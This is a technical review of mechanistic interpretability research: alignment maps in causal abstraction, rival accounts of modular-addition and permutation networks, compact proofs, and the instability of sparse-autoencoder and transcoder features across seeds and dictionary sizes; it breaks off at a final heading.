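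No linear map could do this for every pair of inputs. Swapping a linear subspace of p, q and c makes the output the sum of a term that depends only on the base and a term that depends only on the source. Under Program 1, the output should be the source's a + b multiplied by the base's c, which cannot be written as such a sum.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. For any algorithm and any network that meet the following conditions, some alignment map makes every swap agree with the algorithm:

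- One could list all the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof chooses new coordinates for the activations so that each one alone identifies the entire state of the layer. Each coordinate then contains enough information to work out any variable that the algorithm has computed so far. A swap combines coordinates from different states, and no ordinary input produces such a mixture. The map can therefore act as a lookup table, converting each mixture back into whatever activations give the output that the algorithm predicts.

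Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are realistic for language models. For instance, they prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision produces different activations for different inputs with probability one. If the conditions hold and nothing limits the alignment map, every algorithm that solves the task could get a perfect score, so a perfect score is uninformative.

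### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps and tested them on swaps they had not used in training. The maps were reversible neural networks, which can convert activations into new coordinates and back without losing information.

They first repeated the equality experiment. With linear maps, the scores for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply by the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are in the early layers. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

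The language-model experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. In a typical input, Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then chooses the other name. If the swap sets this variable to its value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the answer should change to "Kristi".

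Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it with the fully trained smaller models, though less accurately. The largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet a sufficiently complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, including at the start. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

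The theorem doesn't cover these failures, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The experiment shows that an alignment map can score well even when the network doesn't, presumably because the map learned to do the task itself from its million training swaps.

When the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, the non-linear map no longer worked on the largest model with random weights. It still scored perfectly on the trained version, where a linear map also did fairly well. The earlier success on random weights may therefore have depended on particular names. But testing on new data doesn't always expose a false alignment, because the maps for random equality networks also scored above 80% on new inputs.

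Some maps that should exist according to the theorem were also hard to learn. All the maps scored about 50% on one proposed algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and does everything else in a final step. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but with 1,280,000 swaps it scored no more than 55% even on the training data. A low score can therefore mean that the map was too simple or poorly trained, rather than that the network lacks the variable.

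### Two networks with a known algorithm

For one task, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm was correct because they had trained networks to follow it. The task is a logical version of Programs 1 and 2. Let A, B and C each say whether a different pair of inputs match:

```
factored:    B and (A or C)
expanded:    (A and B) or (B and C)
```

The two formulas always give the same answer. The factored algorithm first computes B and "A or C", while the expanded one first computes "A and B" and "B and C". The researchers trained some networks so that swaps in the second layer would have the effects that the factored algorithm predicts, and others so that they would match the expanded one. They then froze the networks and tested both algorithms on each. These are the approximate scores for the second layer:

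| Network trained to follow | Factored, linear map | Expanded, linear map | Either, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored algorithm | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Expanded algorithm | 75% | 100% | Almost 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps could barely distinguish between the algorithms. This is good evidence that the choice of map can determine which algorithm appears correct.

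This result is weaker evidence that linear maps give the right answer in ordinary networks. During training, the researchers assigned each variable to particular neurons, so a simple map was certain to fit the correct algorithm. A network that learns without this guidance might store its variables in a more complicated way.

### Restricting the map

The most direct response to the theorem is to allow only simple alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant information in linear subspaces. They also cite evidence that networks don't always store information this way, including a study of recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. Researchers who allow only linear maps could miss real variables in such a network.

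Even among linear maps, it matters which ones a researcher allows. In the networks that Saha and colleagues studied, general linear maps could separate motion from colour, but rotations couldn't.

When there is no good reason to assume linearity, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They could report scores for several maps of increasing complexity, so that an algorithm that needs only a rotation looks better than one that needs a deep network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. They compare this to an older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be. They lean towards linear maps because a linear map's score follows a Pythia model's performance, but they can't justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned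 part of the task too.

Restricting the map doesn't make the explanation unique, either. The 159 perfect mappings in the XOR network used no rotations or non-linear maps. A restriction prevents the map from doing computation that the network is supposed to do, but several algorithms can still fit the network equally well.

### Accounting for every component

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to cover more of the network. The original form of causal abstraction has to account for every state of the network. If an explanation leaves out a component, the analyst should show that the component has no relevant effect.

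This stricter requirement could eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient for the task, but not that the network relies on it. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits that each compute XOR, and either one is enough to produce the right output. An explanation that mentions only one circuit would pass the test of running it alone, but it would be incomplete. Under the stricter requirement, the analyst would have to include both and describe how they combine.

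However, a complete account of a large network may be almost as complicated as the network. It could also leave a choice between algorithms, since the neuron that adds two inputs is both an OR gate and an AND gate even if the account includes every neuron around it.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one. When Méloux and colleagues kept only the circuits with the fewest parts in their experiments, more than one explanation remained. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Stability and description length are other possible criteria.

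### Asking only for prediction and control

Researchers could also stop expecting a unique explanation. For many purposes, it may be enough that an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people change its behaviour. Physicists accept something similar in mechanics, where, as Méloux and colleagues point out, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in terms of different entities but make the same predictions.

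This standard doesn't test whether an intervention works through a pathway the network normally uses, an issue at the center of a dispute about DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping the contents of a subspace can have the expected effect by activating a normally dormant pathway, with the help of a subspace that has no effect on the output.

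Suppose a feature has the value 1 or −1, and three neurons behave as follows:

```
e = the feature
d = the feature
r = 0 for every ordinary input

output = e + 2·r
```

Neuron e normally determines the output. Neuron d has no effect on it, and r is dormant. An analyst who looks only at d and r might choose the diagonal direction between them, which tracks the feature because d does. Let the feature be −1 for the base input and 1 for the source input. Swapping in the source's activity along the diagonal adds 1 to both neurons, so d changes from −1 to 0 and r changes from 0 to 1. Neuron e still contributes −1, but r now contributes 2, so the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as if the feature had changed.

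The swap takes its information from d and affects the output through r. Swapping either neuron alone would not change the output, because r is 0 for both inputs and the output doesn't depend on d. Makelov and colleagues say that researchers need more evidence before claiming that a subspace represents a feature, but they don't conclude that researchers should stop swapping subspaces.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that an explanation found by DAS still predicts the network's behaviour and lets people manipulate it. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also think the supposed illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method and depend on how one defines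 causation.

Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what its explanation is for. The diagonal direction is a good explanation for someone who only wants to swap it to change the output, but a bad one for someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its output, because the normal process depends on e.

The difference can also matter for control. An engineer who believed the diagonal direction held the feature might delete d and r to remove the feature, but the output would stay the same for every ordinary input.

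## Rival accounts of the same network: modular addition and group multiplication

Méloux and colleagues used a computer search to find thousands of explanations for one tiny network. Researchers working by hand have also reached rival explanations of small networks trained on the same task. Two of these disputes concern adding numbers around a circle and combining permutations. Mathematicians understand both tasks completely, so the disagreements are only about how the networks do them.

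### Adding on a circle

Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for the inputs) often formed circles, as in networks that Neel Nanda and colleagues had studied earlier. For addition modulo 12, the number t would sit at 30t degrees on such a circle, so 10 would be at 300° and 3 at 90°.

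The clock algorithm adds the angles. Here 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use trigonometric identities:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B
```

These require multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do.

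The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The number 10 is at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoint of 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, is on the opposite side of the centre at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is 30° again. ReLU units can approximate the doubling without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

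Both algorithms give each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and choose the highest. With 12 numbers on the circle:

```
clock logit  =                       cos(30° · (a + b − c))
pizza logit  ≈  |cos(15° · (a − b))| · cos(30° · (a + b − c))
```

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the pizza algorithm less decisive when the two numbers are far apart on the circle:

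| Sum | Places apart on the circle | Clock logit for the answer 1 | Pizza logit for the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Taking the midpoint fails completely when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint is the centre for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites are still a problem. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle may be close together on another.

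### Measurements that separate the two

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with fixed attention to one with ordinary attention. Both learned the task perfectly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them.

One measure, distance irrelevance, is the standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. An ideal pizza network would score 0, because the difference between the two numbers determines this logit. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

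Another measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of slightly changing each embedding. Adding a small amount to x or to y has the same effect on x + y, but not generally on xy, where the effect of changing x depends on y. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either embedding should have the same effect. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

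The researchers also tested the networks with only some of the circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate and failed at particular differences, as expected of a pizza network. With three, it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%.

On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits and the clock formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that clock terms explain 81% of the variance even in artificial pizza logits, and pizza terms explain 81% in artificial clock logits, so the 75% isn't evidence that the network is partly a clock. A better test is how much more variance the pizza terms explain when added to the clock terms. The increase is 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza logits, but at most 0.12 for the networks the paper examines, which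 were trained on addition modulo 31. Those networks also have a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, so they count as clocks on both tests.

Small changes in design can determine which pattern appears. When Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions, networks with little learned attention looked like pizzas and those with a lot looked like clocks. Wider networks switched at a higher proportion of learned attention. However, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and neither algorithm explains how those networks add.

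### Whether they are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks are two versions of one algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and remainder 4 when divided by 5:

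```
remainder 2 after dividing by 3:   2, 5, 8, 11, 14
remainder 4 after dividing by 5:   4, 9, 14
in both sets:                      14
```

Each of these sets is a coset. This method can't work exactly for 59, because 59 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbours on one of the network's circles. On one circle in the fixed-attention network, each step from one number to the next advances 17 places, and on another it advances 3. On the first, the numbers nearest to 0 are 7 and 52, because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than twice 59. On the second, they are 20 and 39.

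```
near 0 on the circle with steps of 17:   45, 52, 0, 7, 14
near 0 on the circle with steps of 3:    19, 39, 0, 20, 40
in both sets:                            0
```

In a real network, each circle gives every possible answer a smoothly varying score instead of a strict yes or no, and the right answer gets a high score from every circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the right answer to score well above the wrong ones grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

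They also found that the value entering a first-layer neuron is close to a wave in a plus a wave of the same frequency in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left the accuracy unchanged in many different networks, including some with several layers, though later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) similarly reports that each neuron in a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 15 ended up with a single frequency.

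The replacement test is stronger evidence than the label "approximate coset", which excludes very little because its definition lets a run of neighbours extend all the way round the circle. The shared algorithm also doesn't eliminate the original difference. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and they accept that very different clock or pizza circuits could carry it out. They have redescribed the difference as an implementation detail of the shared algorithm.

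Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If attention added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle before reaching the MLP's ReLU units, whereas the midpoints of the two embeddings would fill a disc. They examined groups of neurons with the same frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the values entering the ReLU units formed the same disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Of the designs they compared, only an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a different shape, a torus.

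This is good evidence that the ordinary network doesn't add angles in its attention module. The conflicting gradients may not be a serious objection, because a gradient describes the effect of moving an embedding to a position that no number occupies, while the disc describes only the positions that numbers occupy. The outputs are harder to reconcile, because the right answer's logit depends strongly on the difference between the inputs in one network and much less in the other, and a shared disc doesn't explain why. So the newer work removes a supposed difference at one point in the computation but not the difference in the outputs, which still matters to anyone who wants to know which sums get a network's least confident answers.

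### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, like a shuffle of cards, and multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other. The order matters. Starting from 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third cards and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3, while reversing first gives 2 3 4 1. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual task, which uses five cards. These have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. The network trains on a random 40% of the pairs and is tested on predicting the combined permutation for the remaining 8,640.

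Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this with representations. In this mathematical sense, a representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the shuffles a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c = ab.

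The simplest useful representation assigns each shuffle a single number, 1 if the shuffle is made of an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. The most closely studied network used this representation and one made of 4 × 4 matrices. When the matrices are rotations of a circle, the algorithm becomes the clock.

Predictions from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also reported recovering the matrix for ab from the hidden activations. Networks trained from different random starts learned different representations, so they concluded that the general method is universal but the particular circuits are not. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a theorem guarantees the algorithm gives the right answer, but only experiments can show whether networks use it.

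Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the single numbers 1 and −1. They proposed that most neurons test for membership of a coset, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to position 5. Suppose b comes first and moves card 1 to some position. The combined shuffle takes the card to position 5 only if a moves whatever is in that position to position 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

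```
position that a moves to position 5:    1     2     3     4     5
contribution from a:                    4     2     0    −2    −4

position where b puts card 1:           1     2     3     4     5
contribution from b:                   −4    −2     0     2     4
```

The sum is zero only if the positions match. A positive sum makes the neuron fire, which rules out card 1 ending in position 5. The ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so other neurons have to detect those mismatches. With similar checks for all 25 combinations of card and position, a network can identify the whole shuffle.

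Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. They measured how much each neuron's values varied within the cosets of every possible subgroup. For the vast majority of neurons, the values were nearly constant within the cosets of the best-matching subgroup. Removing the neurons that didn't fit any coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%.

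The output evidence for matrix multiplication can't show which account is right. For the 4 × 4 representation, the diagonal total is one less than the number of cards that ab and c put in the same position. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. A network that counts matching positions will produce the same ranking without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a general connection of this kind between shared cosets and representations.

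Their interventions looked more decisive, but later work made the value of these experiments less clear. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lets a neuron respond to both positive and negative mismatches, so it should help a network that checks cosets. The loss did fall, which the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit, and the effects were in the same direction.

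Wu and colleagues offered an explanation that covers both earlier observations. Four cards can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, one at each corner. Each shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, and a 3 × 3 matrix describes that movement. These matrices form a representation. All the shuffles that send a given corner to the same place form a coset. A neuron that tracks where a corner goes therefore shows both patterns. For five cards, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

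They found that a complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so the five points need at least 25. This explains why networks less often learn another representation that also uses 4 × 4 matrices, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. That representation's smallest set has ten points, so it needs at least 100 neurons.

More recent theory supports part of the representation account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that two-layer networks with squaring units learn a group's representations one at a time. This doesn't settle what networks with ReLU units do, because squaring x + y produces a term containing the product xy, which makes multiplication easy.

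### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To compare the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input also proves its accuracy, but takes longer and needs no explanation. A compact proof is better if the accuracy it guarantees is closer to the true accuracy and if the proof takes less computation to check.

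The procedure first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it then compares the right answer's lead in the idealised network with the most that the real network's deviations could remove from that lead. If the lead is 5 points and the deviations can remove at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could remove 6, the input doesn't count towards the guarantee, even if the network answers it correctly. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but never make it too high.

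For the tetrahedron-like circuits, symmetry makes the lead the same for every input, so a single run of the idealised network is enough to find it. Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on five cards:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Cosets alone | 0% |
| Representations acting on sets of points, all networks | 50.4% |
| The same, for the 55% of networks that fit the explanation on inspection | 91.7% |

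Their method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. Many of the failures visibly departed from the explanation, for example by missing pairs of points. The average of 50.4% is a fairer summary than 91.7%, because the higher number leaves out networks the researchers had already found they couldn't explain.

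The 0% guarantee for the coset account doesn't refute it, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A high guarantee supports an explanation much more strongly than a low one counts against it. But even a high guarantee can't rule out another explanation that would do equally well, since each compact proof is based on only one explanation.

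The method may also be hard to extend to large models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced it using small attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list. The main obstacle was small deviations with no pattern that a proof could exploit. The proof has to assume they combine in the worst way, so they can accumulate until the guarantee is worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method nonetheless because it tests both accuracy and simplicity. Interchange intervention accuracy, by comparison, doesn't measure how much an explanation simplifies the network.

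### When two explanations count as the same

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare whole sets of networks because several explanations can fit a single network, as Méloux and colleagues showed.

The answer depends on how much detail the explanations include. If an explanation specifies every weight, only one network implements it, and changing a single weight would require a different explanation. At the other extreme, an explanation might specify only the inputs and outputs, so that every network that solves the task implements it. Sun and Toneva measure this with interpretive compression, the greatest distance between any two networks that implement the same explanation, which is larger for more abstract explanations.

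By this standard, the clock and pizza algorithms are the same if we describe the network only as combining evidence from several circles, but different if we also specify whether it computes the angle sum or the midpoint. Likewise, the matrix and coset accounts agree if we only need to describe ranking candidates by the number of matching card positions, but not if we need to describe what the neurons compute.

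Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm also depends on which alignment maps are permitted. Unless two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, their midpoint determines their angle sum, so the clock's variable could be recovered from a pizza network with a sufficiently flexible map. Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence cannot be defined independently of a level of abstraction. Researchers who disagree about whether two networks run the same algorithm may therefore need to agree on a level first.

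Sun and Toneva also devised a test, called congruity, that doesn't require anyone to state the explanation. It makes a variant of one network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the variant's activations resemble the original's more than they resemble a second network's. Resemblance is measured by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. The score is near 1 if the variant is no closer to the original than to the second network, and 0 if it is always closer to the original.

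They tried this on six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its contents. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The test separated sorting from counting, but we can't tell from a score of 0.43 whether two ways of sorting count as one algorithm.

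Sun and Toneva also tested pretrained models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where the model has to supply the right name. The average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. The two findings are not fully independent, though, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts of each model they could change.

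## Parts found by optimisation: sparse features and weight components

In the disputes over modular addition and permutations, researchers thought of an algorithm and then looked for it in a network. A language model does too many things for anyone to guess them all. Researchers can instead write a loss function that describes what they want from the parts, and let an optimiser search for parts that score well. The parts it finds depend on the network, but also on the loss function and on settings such as the number of parts allowed.

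### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations. For a list of activations x, the SAE computes:

```
f    = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)       how active each feature is
x̂    = W_dec · f + b_dec             the rebuilt activations
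loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of f)
```

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps most features at zero. Training changes only the SAE, not the network it describes. Each feature's direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each token.

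Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes to explain how the size of the dictionary affects the features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along separate, perpendicular directions. A dictionary with six features has room for each colour and each shape, while one with nine has room for every combination. Both can rebuild the activations for a blue square exactly:

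| Dictionary | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 colours and 3 shapes | blue at 1, square at 1 | 2λ |
| 9 combinations | blue square at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The nine colour-shape combinations give a lower loss than the six colour and shape features, although the network represents colour and shape separately. With TopK, the six features can't represent a blue square if k = 1, but they do as well as the nine combinations if k = 2. The network determines which activations occur, but the analyst may find either colours and shapes or coloured shapes, depending on the loss and the settings.

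This resembles what researchers call feature splitting in real dictionaries. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three features in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

To find out what else a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues took eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, which usually meant a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every existing feature. Adding these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 of this kind, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding features with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because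 they duplicated information already in the smaller SAE. The reconstruction error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so it did not indicate a natural number of features.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. The second SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model could pick the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Many features of large SAEs can therefore be divided. But the second SAE left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained, and its size and sparsity also have to be chosen, so its parts aren't necessarily basic either.

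### Features that depend on the random seed

An analyst chooses the dictionary size deliberately, but the seed that sets an SAE's random starting weights is arbitrary. A feature that depends on the seed is therefore hard to attribute to the network alone.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

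Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Larger dictionaries generally overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10.

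In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and dictionary size differed and a match required only similar decoder directions.

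Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly allows for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The unstable features from different runs also had something in common, even though they didn't match individually. Suppose activations spread over a plane. Three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild any point on it, and so can three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature in one set is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match even though both sets describe the same plane.

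Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features closely fitted the unstable features from other runs. They reproduced it with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. In cases like this, the seed determines only the directions within a subspace set by the network. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

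The method of enforcing sparsity also affects stability. The table compares SAEs of the same size for the same layer. JumpReLU is a variant in which each feature must exceed a learned threshold to activate.

| Method | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
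| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable method explains the least variation, so stability alone doesn't justify choosing it. A loss that favours coloured shapes over separate colours and shapes could produce the same nine combinations every time. Stability is still informative, because it collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of those SAEs' features could still score well in automatic interpretability tests, so stability distinguished the trained model from the random one better than sensible labels did.

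### Whether an unstable dictionary is still useful

Leask and colleagues think SAEs can be useful without finding a unique set of features, and so do Paulo and Belrose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task, such as steering a model or making it forget something. An "Einstein" feature is useful for steering if strengthening it makes the model write about Einstein, whether or not another SAE has the same feature.

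This reply doesn't apply to tasks that need a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that it will never lie. If one dictionary lacks a feature for deception, training with another seed might have found it. Combining runs can reduce this instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

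### Features that write to many layers

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder is a sparse layer that replaces an MLP, reading the MLP's input and predicting its output. Ordinary transcoders have a separate dictionary for each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, with a different direction for each. The prediction for the MLP in layer 3 is therefore a sum of contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3.

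If several layers strengthen the same signal, a CLT can describe this with one feature instead of a near-copy in every layer. But the description may then have fewer steps than the computation. Suppose two networks each store three results, p, q and r, in separate parts of the residual stream:

```
            Network A       Network B
layer 1     p = ReLU(x)     p = ReLU(x)
layer 2     q = p           q = ReLU(x)
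layer 3     r = q           r = ReLU(x)
```

A single feature that reads x at layer 1 and writes p, q and r reproduces both networks perfectly. This is a fair description of Network B, whose three layers do the same thing in parallel. Network A takes three dependent steps, which the CLT merges into one. Deleting p makes q and r zero in Network A but not in Network B.

The merged description has a lower sparsity penalty than a chain of three features, and the training term for matching the MLPs' outputs on ordinary inputs doesn't penalise it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can show that a model's layers need not be separate levels, but its training loss partly determines the number of steps in its account. Researchers have to intervene on the original network to check that number.

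Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found another way transcoders can differ from the network. They replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders trained to preserve its final output. During training, some transcoders received the original model's activations, and others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

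Ordinary transcoders trained on the original activations increased the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's errors. Transcoders trained with the errors did badly without them, and CLTs showed the same pattern. A transcoder that computed what its MLP computes would do well in both tests, but these had adapted to their training conditions. Transcoders trained one at a time were less fragile, but running all four together still increased the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

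### Splitting the weights

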